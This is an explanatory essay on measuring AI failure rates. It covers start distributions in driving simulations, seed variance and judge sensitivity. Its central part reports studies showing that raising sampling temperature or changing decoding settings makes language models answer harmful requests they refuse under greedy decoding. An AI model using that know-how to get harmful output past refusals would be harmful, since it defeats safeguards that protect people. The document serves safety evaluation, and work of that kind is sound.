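How familiar the agents were with the test roads depends on the pool size. Each agent trained for a million steps, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so each agent played at least about 1,000 episodes. If training drew scenarios evenly, an agent with a pool of 100 would have driven each test road about ten times or more. With a pool of 10,000 and 1,000 episodes, it would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing any particular road. Many test roads may have been new to the agents after all,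 but Tetteh and Fleming can't check because they have no record of which scenarios came up in training.

A seed may also fix less than its user expects. MetaDrive draws the traffic separately, so two tests on the same road can have different cars. For the later test, Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic and created a new simulator for every episode, and repeated episodes then gave identical results. Rerunning a road under this setup therefore can't reveal a crash that only different traffic would cause.

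Failure rates can be lower on unseen layouts. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a safety layer for simulated cars, mainly on a road where traffic merges, and held out three other layouts. Without the safety layer, cars crashed in 14.76% of episodes on the merging road and 11.76% on a held-out highway. With it, the rates were 1.88% and 0.34%. The highway may be easier than the merge, so a low rate on a held-out layout doesn't show that the system will be safe on harder roads.

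Benchmarks can also miss danger because the agent never gets far enough from its start. Tetteh and Fleming tested agents on a Safety-Gymnasium racetrack with seven goals in sequence and barriers clustered around the goals. No agent completed even the first stage, and agents with lower costs had mostly just driven less. Episodes used the same distribution of starts as training, so the test gives little evidence about how these agents would drive on the rest of the track. Starting some episodes further along the track would test this.

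### Starts that the agent would never reach

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) classify states by whether and how a trained agent could reach them. The agent reaches on-policy states by acting as it normally does. It could reach off-policy states by taking other actions, but normally doesn't. Unreachable states obey the rules of the game, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the usual start.

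They rebuilt the game Amidar so they could edit its state. The player earns reward by walking along the segments of a grid and dies if it touches an enemy. In one example, they marked a single segment as already walked, and a trained agent's reward fell by a factor of about ten. When they moved the player to a random square before the game began, the agent mostly stood still and often died without completing a segment.

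Such a result could mean that the agent is bad or that no agent could do well from that start. To find out which, Witty and colleagues trained new agents on the altered starts. Those trained with random player positions earned 90% of the normal reward, so the starts were playable and the problem was the original agent. A low score in this check is harder to interpret. Agents trained with some enemies removed earned only 14% of the normal reward, probably because training went badly, since fewer enemies should make the game less dangerous.

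Witty and colleagues also tried to avoid hopeless starts. They kept at least one empty square between the player and any enemy. For human starts, they used only games that lasted more than 1,000 steps and took states from step 900 or earlier, so the person had survived for at least another 100 steps. This rules out starts where death was imminent. But using only long games also leaves out situations that weaker players get into, which a safety evaluator might need if the system has to take over from ordinary people.

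*Explore-Go* (2024) instead calls a test state unreachable if the agent couldn't get there from any of its training starts. Such states might still be common in use. A robot that trained only indoors can't walk from its training rooms into a field, but a farmer may switch it on there. To estimate the target rate, an evaluator needs to know which states can arise in use, whether or not they could arise in training.

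### Too narrow and too wide

Suppose a car brakes automatically when its sensors detect an obstacle, and each test episode begins at that moment. The car can't swerve. Good brakes would slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so at a speed of v metres per second it would need v²/16 metres to stop. This car has a fault that halves its braking force, so it needs v²/8 metres.

In use, the car always travels at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. With its faulty brakes, it needs 50 metres to stop, whereas a car with good brakes would need 25. In 99% of encounters, the sensors detect the obstacle at least 60 metres away. In the other 1%, which happen just after bends, they detect it between 30 and 45 metres away, and the car hits it. The target rate is therefore 1%.

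An evaluator who tests only on straight roads starts every episode at 60 metres or more and measures a failure rate of 0%. Running more episodes will not change the rate, because none of them starts in the dangerous region. Another evaluator tries to cover every possibility by drawing the speed evenly from 0 to 40 metres per second and the distance evenly from 0 to 100 metres.

| How the evaluator draws starts | Faulty brakes | Good brakes |
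|---|---|---|
| Straight roads only | 0% | 0% |
| As they occur in use | 1% | 0% |
| Evenly over all speeds and distances | 53% | 33% |
| Evenly, but only where good brakes could stop in time | 29% | 0% |

The even draw overstates the faulty car's failure rate by a factor of 53. No policy could avoid a crash from a third of its starts. Removing these starts lowers the measured rate to 29%, which is still far too high. Nearly four-fifths of the remaining failures begin at speeds above 20 metres per second, which this car never reaches.

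Some doomed starts do belong in a test. If people sometimes step out five metres in front of the car, those crashes are part of the target rate even though braking can't prevent them. An agent can also get itself into a doomed state, for example by approaching a blind bend too fast. To measure how often that happens, the evaluator has to start the episode before the bend. If the crash is already unavoidable when the episode starts, an agent that would have slowed down crashes just as one that drives too fast does.

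A start distribution should match the situations in which the agent takes control in use, and how often each one occurs. Combinations of quantities should match too, not just the range of each one. A car may often travel fast, and in car parks it may often have an obstacle five metres ahead, but the two rarely happen together. For a driving system that takes over from a person, starts recorded from ordinary drivers are a good choice. A cleaning robot that always sets off from its dock should also start there in the test, which should vary the rooms and the objects in them instead.

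Evaluators sometimes start episodes partway through a task to save time, or use a learned failure predictor to favour dangerous starts. If they favour dangerous starts, they have to correct for how often those starts occur in use. Starts partway through a task should reflect the states that the tested agent reaches, which can change whenever developers retrain it. Starts recorded from an older version may include problems that the new version avoids and omit problems that only the new version runs into.

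## How does sampling temperature change how often a language model behaves unsafely?

Sampling temperature acts on a language model's own choices, unlike random starts and action noise, which act on an agent's surroundings. The same model can therefore have a different failure rate at every temperature without being retrained.

For each possible next token, the model produces a score called a logit. Software divides each logit by the temperature T, then turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

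P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over every token the model could produce. At T = 1, the formula gives the probabilities the model learned in training. A lower temperature magnifies the differences between logits, which favours the most likely token, and a higher temperature shrinks them. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software decodes greedily at that setting.

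### Two requests at five temperatures

Suppose a single token decides whether a model refuses a harmful request or complies with it, and the logit for refusing is 4 higher than the logit for complying. The formula then reduces to P(comply) = 1 / (1 + e^(4/T)). For another request, the logit for complying is about 0.4 higher, so the model complies 60% of the time at temperature 1. The table gives the probability that the model complies with each request.

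| Temperature | Refusing leads by 4 | Complying leads by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.0002% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 0.33% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 1.8% | 60% |
| 2.0 | 11.9% | 55% |

If the product samples at temperature 1.0, a greedy test misses failures on the request the model usually refuses and overstates the failure rate on the request it usually answers. The net error depends on the mix of prompts. In a benchmark with 90 requests like the one in the middle column and 10 like the one on the right, the failure rate is 10% under greedy decoding, 6.7% at temperature 0.7, 7.6% at 1.0 and 16.2% at 2.0. The greedy rate is higher than the rate at 1.0, even though the greedy test misses every failure on 90 of the 100 requests.

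Benchmarks of harmful requests tend to contain mostly prompts that the model usually refuses, so greedy tests are more likely to underestimate than overestimate the failure rate. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this happens in tests of deliberate attacks, where judging a model by one greedy answer overestimates its robustness.

### Top-p and top-k

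Many products also discard improbable tokens. In top-p sampling, the software ranks tokens by probability and keeps them from the top down until their probabilities add up to p. In Google Cloud's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so setting top-p to 0.5 keeps only the first two. Top-k sampling instead keeps the k most probable tokens.

In the example where refusing leads by 4 logits, the model refuses 98.2% of the time at temperature 1. A top-p of 0.95 therefore removes the option of complying, so the failure rate falls from 1.8% to zero. An evaluator who leaves top-p at 0.95 while testing a product that doesn't use it will never see this failure, however many samples they take.

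The order of the steps also matters. If the software applies the temperature before the top-p cut, the probability of refusing drops below 95% once the temperature passes about 1.36. The model can then comply, with a probability that starts at 5% and rises to 11.9% at temperature 2.0. If the software applies the cut first, as in Google Cloud's description, the model never complies at any temperature. Two evaluators could therefore both report "temperature 2.0, top-p 0.95" for the same model, while one measures 0% and the other 11.9%.

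### A response is many draws

Picking the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable behaviour. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sure" 40% of the time, "Sorry" 30% of the time and "Unfortunately" 30% of the time, and that it complies after "Sure" and refuses after the other two. Its failure rate under sampling is 40%, but greedy decoding always picks "Sure", so the failure rate measured with greedy decoding is 100%.

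*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) describes a similar case. After a model writes "I", the most probable next token may be "think", which leads away from a refusal, although "cannot", "can't" and "'m sorry" together have substantial probability.

The opening tokens have a particularly large effect on refusals. Howard and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on harmful requests from one benchmark. Under greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". When the model answered the refused prompts again at temperature 2.0, 43% of its responses departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening, and the rest refused in other words.

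Small changes in the probability of an unsafe action can add up over a long task. An agent might run 50 commands and, at temperature 1.0, have a 0.1% chance each time of choosing a destructive command over a safe one. If one token decides each command and the choices are independent, the agent does damage in 4.9% of tasks. At temperature 0.7, the chance per command falls to about 0.005%, and the agent does damage in 0.26% of tasks. Real agents can sometimes notice and undo a mistake, or make a further mistake because of an earlier one, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

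### What happened to 876 harmful requests

Larsen tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful requests at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five seeds at each temperature, for a total of 70,080 responses. Larsen switched off top-p and top-k sampling. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial help with warnings, or compliance.

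The table gives the share of requests that "flipped", meaning that the five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

On average, 7.8% of requests flipped under greedy decoding and 19.4% flipped at temperature 1.0. The largest increase came between greedy decoding and a temperature of 0.3.

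The flips at temperature zero come partly from numerical differences between supposedly identical runs and partly from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0. To measure the judge's share, Larsen looked at requests for which all five greedy responses were exactly the same, so any difference in their labels must come from the judge. The labels differed for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama 3.1 and for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. Qwen 2.5 had 81 flips at temperature zero, so the judge caused at least 9 of them. If the judge's labels varied at the same rate on the other requests, it would have caused about 51.

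Many flips also involve no full compliance. On average, 24.9% of requests received more than one label across their 20 responses. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the figure fell to 11.4%. More than half of the requests that flipped therefore moved only between refusal and partial help. Whether that is a safety problem depends on what the partial answers contain.

Larsen measures consistency with a Safety Stability Index, the share of responses to a request that have the most common label for that request. If a model refuses 19 times out of 20, the index is 0.95. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. The average index, calculated separately at each temperature, fell from 0.977 under greedy decoding to 0.942 at temperature 1.0.

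The index measures consistency, so a model that complied with every harmful request every time would score 1.0, the maximum. Of the four models, Gemma 3 had the highest average index (0.965) but refused the smallest share of requests (78.6%), while Qwen 3 tied for the lowest index (0.938) and refused the largest share (92.5%).

Instability and failure rates can also move in opposite directions as temperature changes. Llama 3.1 had the most flips at temperature 1.0, but its compliance rate was also lowest there, at 3.0%, compared with 5.9% across all four temperatures. Larsen used a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, for these rates. Larsen suggests that high-temperature responses may have been too incoherent to be useful.

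The requests for copyrighted text suggest other explanations. They had by far the least stable labels and the highest compliance rate, at 45.9%. A model that is slightly more likely to comply than to refuse will comply nearly every time at low temperature and less often at 1.0, as in the example where complying leads by 0.4. Sampling could also introduce mistakes into a memorised passage, and the judge might then no longer count the response as full compliance. Compliance rates for each kind of request at each temperature would help to separate these explanations.

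### Are three samples enough?

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, based on a simulation with Llama 3.1's responses. The simulation used the most common of a prompt's 20 labels as the "ground truth" and measured how often the majority label in a smaller sample matched it. The labels matched 92.5% of the time with one response, 95.1% with three and 97.8% with ten.

With temperature held fixed, the ground truth was the majority label from five seeds. A single response matched that label 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

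This advice suits someone who wants to know what the model usually does with a prompt, but a majority label is a poor ground truth for safety. If a model complies once in 20 tries, the simulation counts the prompt as safe and the one compliant response as a mistake. Three samples have only a 3% chance of catching a failure that occurs 1% of the time, and an evaluator would need 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

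Sampling one response per prompt gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average failure rate. Some prompts that usually pass will happen to fail, and some that usually fail will happen to pass, but these errors cancel on average. The 92.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that a single-response test gets the failure rate wrong by 7.5 percentage points.

Majority voting biases the measured failure rate. If every prompt in a benchmark fails 20% of the time, single responses give a failure rate of 20% on average. A majority vote among three responses gives 10.4%, and a majority vote among 20 gives almost zero. Voting therefore hides minority behaviour much as greedy decoding does. An evaluator who takes several samples should average their labels instead.

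### Larger models and higher temperatures

Howard and colleagues tested seven open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models should have refused. They first recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten responses to each prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Three judge models voted on whether each response was a refusal.

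At temperature 2.0, the models still refused in an average of 91.9% of responses to prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. The lowest figure was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model, on one of the three benchmarks. The table gives the share of these prompts for which at least one of ten sampled responses was readable and not a refusal.

| Model | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
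| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

The share rose with temperature in all seven models, while the prompts, the number of tries and each model's top-p or similar settings stayed the same. This is strong evidence that raising the temperature weakens the refusals these models give under greedy decoding. Larger models were not consistently safer, since the 27-billion-parameter model did worse at temperature 2.0 than most of the smaller ones.

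The table is weaker evidence about the overall failure rate. Howard and colleagues selected prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding, so sampling could only lower the refusal rate or leave it unchanged. The table leaves out prompts that a model answers under greedy decoding but sometimes refuses when sampled. Some of the selected prompts were harmless, so answering them was correct.

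For Llama-3.1, Howard and colleagues also report accuracy across all prompts, counting it as correct to refuse a harmful prompt or answer a harmless one. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points between temperatures 1.0 and 2.0, depending on the benchmark. The drop is much smaller than the rise from 3.2% to 15.6% might suggest, but accuracy combines two kinds of error, answering harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

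Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.0, but their results were very different. Larsen found flips on 23.6% of requests with five samples, whereas Howard and colleagues found a departure from refusal on 3.2% of prompts with ten. The prompts and judges differed, and Larsen's count also includes partial answers and requests that the model usually answers. Even at the same temperature, the sampling differed. Larsen drew from all tokens, while Howard and colleagues used "p-less" sampling, which excludes improbable tokens with a cut-off that adapts to how spread out the probabilities are.

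Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever a model offered it, so none of the models they tested reasoned before answering. In a reasoning model, temperature also affects the hundreds or thousands of tokens that come before the answer. An unlikely token could start a line of reasoning that ends in compliance, or later reasoning could correct it. The results for short answers therefore aren't enough to determine how temperature affects the failure rates of reasoning models or of agents that use tools.

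### When high temperatures produce nonsense

At any given point, many tokens in a model's vocabulary make no sense, and high temperatures raise their combined probability. Suppose the best token leads 100,000 others by 20 logits each. At temperature 1.0, the software picks the best token 99.98% of the time. At 2.0, it does so only 18% of the time, and almost every other choice is nonsense.

Top-k protects against this better than top-p. With k = 20, the model samples from only 20 tokens and still picks the best one 99.9% of the time at temperature 2.0. If the software applies the temperature first, a top-p of 0.9 keeps tens of thousands of bad tokens to reach 90% of the total probability. Howard and colleagues' results fit this. With a top-p of 0.9 alone, their detector flagged 70.5% of Llama-3.1's responses as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at 2.0, so they switched that model to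 p-less sampling. The other six models used top-k.

Nonsense responses can raise or lower the measured failure rate, depending on the judge. Suppose 30% of responses are nonsense, and 10% of the readable ones are unsafe and the rest are refusals. A judge that looks for harmful content may label the nonsense safe, which gives a failure rate of 7%. A rule that counts every response without a refusal phrase as a failure would give a rate of 37%. Excluding the nonsense gives 10%. Howard and colleagues found that judge models label degenerate text unreliably, so they used a separate detector for it and counted it as neither refusal nor compliance. Evaluators who test at high temperatures should report the share of nonsense alongside the failure rate.

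### Testing at a different temperature from the product

An evaluator can't convert a failure rate from one temperature to another with a general formula. Suppose two benchmarks both have a failure rate of 2% at temperature 1.0. In the first, every prompt fails 2% of the time, and in the second, two prompts in a hundred always fail. If a single token decides each response, lowering the temperature to 0.7 cuts the rate on the first benchmark to 0.38% and leaves the second at 2%.

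Lower temperatures may also make a model less capable. A user's forum post, *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, quotes a note in Google's developer tool saying that Gemini 3 gives its best results at 1.0 and that lower values may affect its reasoning. The user had the opposite experience with programming, where a temperature of 1.0 led the model to make many unrequested changes, though one user's report is weak evidence. In a safety test, a model that reasons badly may be less able to carry out a harmful task, and an agent that makes unrequested changes may do damage by accident.

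An evaluator can test a model at a higher temperature, such as 1.5, to find requests that it sometimes answers unsafely, then measure how often it answers them unsafely at the product's own temperature. Evaluators shouldn't use the rate at 1.5 as the product's failure rate unless people will use the model at that setting.

Anyone who downloads an open model can choose its temperature, so people may well run the same model at different temperatures. Howard and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the decoding settings substantially raised the rate of harmful responses from such models. A developer who releases an open model should therefore test it at several temperatures.

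A product may also combine decoding methods. Howard and colleagues propose starting each answer with greedy decoding, returning the greedy answer if it is a refusal, and otherwise starting again at a high temperature. Among prompts that were refused under greedy decoding, this reduced the share with at least one readable non-refusal in ten tries at temperature 2.0 from 14.5–38.2% to 1.5–11.9%. Some non-refusals remained because the software did not recognise every refusal. A test of such a product needs to run the whole procedure, because testing with only greedy decoding or only sampling would not measure the product's failure rate.

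### Models with no temperature setting

Leading providers have stopped letting outside evaluators set the temperature on many of their models. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so evaluators can't set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer "none", but choosing it means testing the model without its reasoning.

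Anthropic tells developers in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values return an error. Google ignores all three settings for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and has announced that future model generations will return an error instead. Google recommends putting explicit rules in the system instruction to make responses more predictable, but this changes the prompt, so it isn't a substitute for greedy decoding in a safety test.

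These restrictions prevent the common mistake of testing a model greedily when its customers get sampled responses. But they also prevent outsiders from measuring how much temperature affects the failure rate, and they make new results harder to compare with older ones. If an evaluator tested last year's model greedily and this year's at the provider's fixed setting, part of any difference in failure rate may come from the decoding.

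A service that ignores a temperature setting can mislead evaluators more than one that returns an error. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluator could request temperatures of 0 and 1.0 through it, get nearly the same failure rate, and conclude that temperature has no effect on safety. Evaluators can check for this by sending the same short-story prompt 20 times at temperature zero. If the stories are all different, the setting probably had no effect.

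## How far does the rate move when only the seed changes?

People who test AI systems use the word "seed" for three different things. When a team trains a driving agent in a simulator, the training seed fixes the chance events of training, such as the starting weights of the agent's neural network, the roads it practises on and the random actions it tries. The evaluation seed fixes the test episodes. A language model also has a decoding seed, which fixes the random draws that select its tokens. Even with every seed fixed, repeating the training and testing can give a different result.

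A new evaluation or decoding seed changes only the estimate of a system's failure rate, but a new training seed produces a different agent, which may be safer or more dangerous. Testing one agent for longer can't show what the next training run would produce. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) also point out that a single finished policy can get very different results from one episode to the next, and they treat this separately from differences between training runs.

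### Training the same agent again

Safe reinforcement learning methods train agents to pursue reward while keeping cost below a limit. Training is slow, so a study may include only three agents per method. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a suite of simulated robot tasks that runs much faster, and used the speed to measure how misleading results from a few seeds can be. They trained agents with eight methods on eight tasks, using 20 seeds for each combination, and tested each finished agent for 128 episodes.

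They then computed a 95% confidence interval for the average score across seeds and expressed half its width as a percentage of that average. Averaged over tasks, methods, reward and cost, the half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Suppose a method's average cost is 20 and CRAX's limit of 25 applies. Intervals of these sizes would run from 2 to 38 with two seeds, from 12 to 28 with three and from 15.6 to 24.4 with five. A researcher could conclude that the average is within the limit only with five seeds.

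Some tasks need more seeds than others. With ten seeds, the interval's half-width was around 5% on the two easiest tasks and 30% on three others. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did because the first three agents happened to be alike, so a researcher who had trained only those three would have seen no sign of a problem.

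A narrow interval for the average doesn't mean that the agents are alike, because the interval also shrinks as seeds are added. Under the standard formula for small samples, going from three seeds to five halves the interval even if the spread between agents stays the same. With enough seeds, the interval becomes very narrow even if individual agents range from safe to dangerous.

Tetteh and Fleming published the catastrophe rate of every driving agent they trained. The table gives the rates from their later test on the hardest roads, where each agent drove 50 episodes.

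| Training seed | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 26% | 24% |
| 123 | 22% | 10% |
| 456 | 60% | 18% |
| 789 | 14% | 40% |
| 1337 | 34% | 12% |
| 2024 | 44% | 24% |
| 2718 | 24% | 20% |
| 3141 | 26% | 20% |
| 4242 | 34% | 20% |
| 5555 | 32% | 6% |

The new method appears to nearly triple catastrophes when only seed 789 is used and to prevent 70% of them when only seed 456 is used. The average reduction is 18.7 percentage points over the first three seeds and 12.2 over all ten.

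Fifty episodes are too few to measure each agent precisely, so some of this spread is due to chance. If every agent had a true rate of 31.6%, the standard method's average, and drove 50 separately drawn roads, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. The standard method's actual standard deviation is 12.2 points, so most of the variation probably reflects real differences between the agents.

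### What averages over seeds leave out

Suppose ten training seeds produce nine agents that never fail and one that fails in 10% of episodes. The average failure rate, 1%, is the right figure for someone about to deploy one of the ten at random. Once a developer has picked an agent and installed it in a thousand robots, the relevant rate is that agent's own, either 0% or 10%, and it applies to all thousand robots.

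A study can easily miss such an agent. If one training run in ten produces a bad agent, a study with three seeds has a 73% chance of including none, and a study with ten seeds has a 35% chance. A researcher would need 29 seeds for a 95% chance of training at least one.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports two kinds of average for ten agents trained with each method and tested for 1,000 episodes each. In one task, a simulated drone had to fly a vertical loop without rising above a ceiling at 3 metres. With CPO, a common algorithm for safe reinforcement learning, the drone broke this rule in 30.0% of all episodes. The interquartile mean, which leaves out roughly the best and worst quarters of the agents and averages the rest, was 16.7%. Seven agents that never fail and three that always fail would produce both figures, if the interquartile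 mean drops the two best and two worst agents.

Researchers use the interquartile mean so that an outlier can't dominate the average, but in a safety test the outlier may be the important result. Yun and colleagues also tested a method that heavily penalises the agent for each violation. With this method, the drone rose above the ceiling in about 0.1% of all episodes, but the interquartile mean was 0%. Missing these violations mattered little in this case, because the drone never exceeded the limit by more than 4 millimetres.

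To measure how much one policy's results vary between episodes, Flageat and colleagues recommend the median distance from the median result, which has a similar weakness. They introduce the problem of variation with the example of a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%. If every superb breakfast gets the same score, the median distance is zero, and the robot appears perfectly consistent.

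An average over three agents can hide an unsafe one. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) trained three agents per method and tested each for 20 episodes. They divided each cost by the permitted cost and called a method safe on a task if the average was below 1. Their own method averaged 0.68 on a task that rewards a drone for flying fast between two boundaries, with a standard deviation of 1.18 across the three agents. Costs can't be negative, so three costs with this average can be this spread out only if two are almost zero and the third is about 2. The method therefore counted as safe even though one of its three agents had about twice the permitted cost.

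On another task, a rival method had an average of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 1.92. By the same reasoning, two of its agents had almost no cost and the third had about 3.3 times the limit. This method counted as unsafe, even though each method had produced one bad agent in three. A list of the individual results would have shown this.

### Choosing the best agent

Developers usually train several agents, save copies called checkpoints during each run, and deploy the checkpoint that does best in a test. If they report the failure rate from that same test, it will be too low on average, because they chose that checkpoint partly for its luck in the test episodes.

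Suppose ten agents all fail in 10% of episodes, and a developer tests each one on 20 episodes. Each agent has a 12% chance of having no failures, so there is a 73% chance that at least one of them has none. The lowest of the ten measured rates averages 1.4%. With 50 checkpoints that have the same true failure rate, each tested on separate episodes, at least one is almost certain to have no failures.

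Choosing the agent on one set of episodes and measuring its failure rate on new ones removes this bias. In this example, the second test would give 10% on average. Choosing is still worthwhile when the agents' true failure rates differ, because it lowers the rate that people will encounter. The safest of Tetteh and Fleming's agents on the hardest roads had 3 catastrophes in 50 episodes, but that low count was probably due partly to luck, and finding out how much would require a test on new roads. Tomilin and colleagues avoid this bias by reporting each agent's results at the end of training, even if an earlier checkpoint did better.

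To measure the failure rate of a whole procedure, such as training ten agents and keeping the best, a researcher has to repeat the procedure several times, with ten new agents each time, and test each best agent on fresh episodes.

### Training seeds in language models

Language models have training seeds too. When a developer fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, the seed can fix the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different models. Larsen and Howard and colleagues tested released models, each the result of one training run. The failure rates they measured may not apply to other models trained in the same way.

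The distinction matters when a developer wants to know whether a change in training made a model less safe. Suppose they fine-tune a chatbot on a new set of customer conversations, and harmful answers rise from 1% to 3%. The new data may be responsible, or the same data with another seed might have given 1%. Testing this one model on ten thousand more prompts would measure its failure rate more precisely, but wouldn't show whether the data caused the increase. The developer needs to fine-tune several times on the new data and several times on the old data, with a different seed each time, then compare the two groups.

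### Evaluation and decoding seeds

Once an agent is trained, the evaluation seed decides which episodes are in the test. If an agent truly fails in 10% of episodes, a test of 20 episodes will give a rate of 0% about one time in eight, and 20% or more about as often. Evaluators comparing two agents can remove part of this noise by giving both the same episodes, so that neither gets an easier test.

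Matching episodes between agents works only if the simulator starts from the same state each time it is given the same seed. Tetteh and Fleming found that Bullet Safety-Gym, one of their simulators, did not, so they ran 200 episodes per agent instead. Three agents trained with the standard method for a million steps had catastrophe rates of 11.5%, 14.0% and 16.0%. Chance in 200 episodes could easily produce that much variation between three identical agents, so the training seed may matter far less on this task than on the hardest roads.

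With a language model, the effect of the decoding seed depends on how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose a benchmark of 400 prompts has an average failure rate of 5%. If every prompt fails 5% of the time, about 19 seeds in 20 will give a measured rate between 3% and 7%. If 20 prompts always fail and the other 380 never do, every seed will give exactly 5%. A different set of 400 prompts could still give a very different rate in the second case, so a rate that is stable across seeds isn't necessarily reliable.

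Evaluators can make the noise much worse by restarting the random generator from the same seed before each prompt. Suppose the first token determines whether the model complies, and the model has the same 5% probability of complying with each of 400 requests. Every request then gets the same random draw, so all 400 have the same outcome and the measured rate is either 0% or 100%. Real prompts have different probabilities, which weakens the effect, but their outcomes are still linked. Setting the seed once for the whole test, or giving each prompt its own seed, is safer.

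### Repeats with every seed fixed

The small numerical differences behind some of Larsen's flips under greedy decoding come from rounding.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

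When a language model runs, the graphics processor splits long sums into parts before combining them. The way it splits them can depend on how many requests it is processing together. The logits for the same prompt may therefore differ in their last digits between busy and quiet moments.

Usually the same token still comes first. But if "Sorry" has a logit of 12.00001 and "Sure" has a logit of 12.00000, a tiny shift can put "Sure" ahead. The model continues from whichever token is picked, so one run can end in a refusal and a nearly identical run in a harmful answer. Longer responses have more chances to diverge. If one token in a thousand is close enough to a tie to flip, 26% of 300-token responses will diverge somewhere, although many of these changes will only replace one harmless word with another.

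Rounding has almost no effect on the failure rate when the model samples at temperature 1.0, because the probabilities of two nearly tied tokens stay almost equal. Under greedy decoding, the same rounding can change which one the model picks, and so move a prompt from never failing to always failing.

Evaluators who run a model on their own hardware can prevent this with software that splits every sum the same way, however many requests it is processing. This is slower, because the fastest way to split a sum depends on the number of requests. Processing one request at a time also keeps the arithmetic consistent, but it leaves much of the processor idle.

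An engineer checking whether a code change altered a model's answers may accept this drawback. Determinism is less useful for estimating the target rate of a product that uses greedy decoding, because the provider's servers process users' requests in batches of varying size. If a prompt gets an unsafe answer in 30% of those batches, its failure probability in use is 30%, but a deterministic test would record either 0% or 100%.

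Small numerical differences can have larger consequences during training because they can change an agent's actions, and so the experience it learns from next. Tetteh and Fleming trained a second group of agents to test an adjustment to their new method, then discovered that the adjustment had never taken effect, so both groups had been trained with the same settings. On the hardest roads, the four seeds that both groups shared had an average catastrophe rate of 23% in the first group and 34.5% in the second. This 11.5-point gap is almost as large as the 12.2-point improvement they measured for the new method. They don't identify the cause, but their computing cluster had several models of graphics processor, which may have rounded differently.

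They also repeated five training runs on a simulated racetrack with identical settings. In four of the five pairs, the cost differed more than twofold at some stage of training. This difference is weaker evidence than one between finished agents, since the runs may have converged again by the end.

### The judge's instructions

The measured rate can also change when the responses stay the same and only the judge's instructions change. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected one greedy response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged all the responses under 12 sets of instructions, which were worded differently but used the same definition of harm. Half had the judge assess each claim in a response separately, and the other half had it give a single overall verdict. Half of the 12 also gave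 the judge the role of an expert. The table shows the lowest and highest harmful rates for each model.

| Model tested | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

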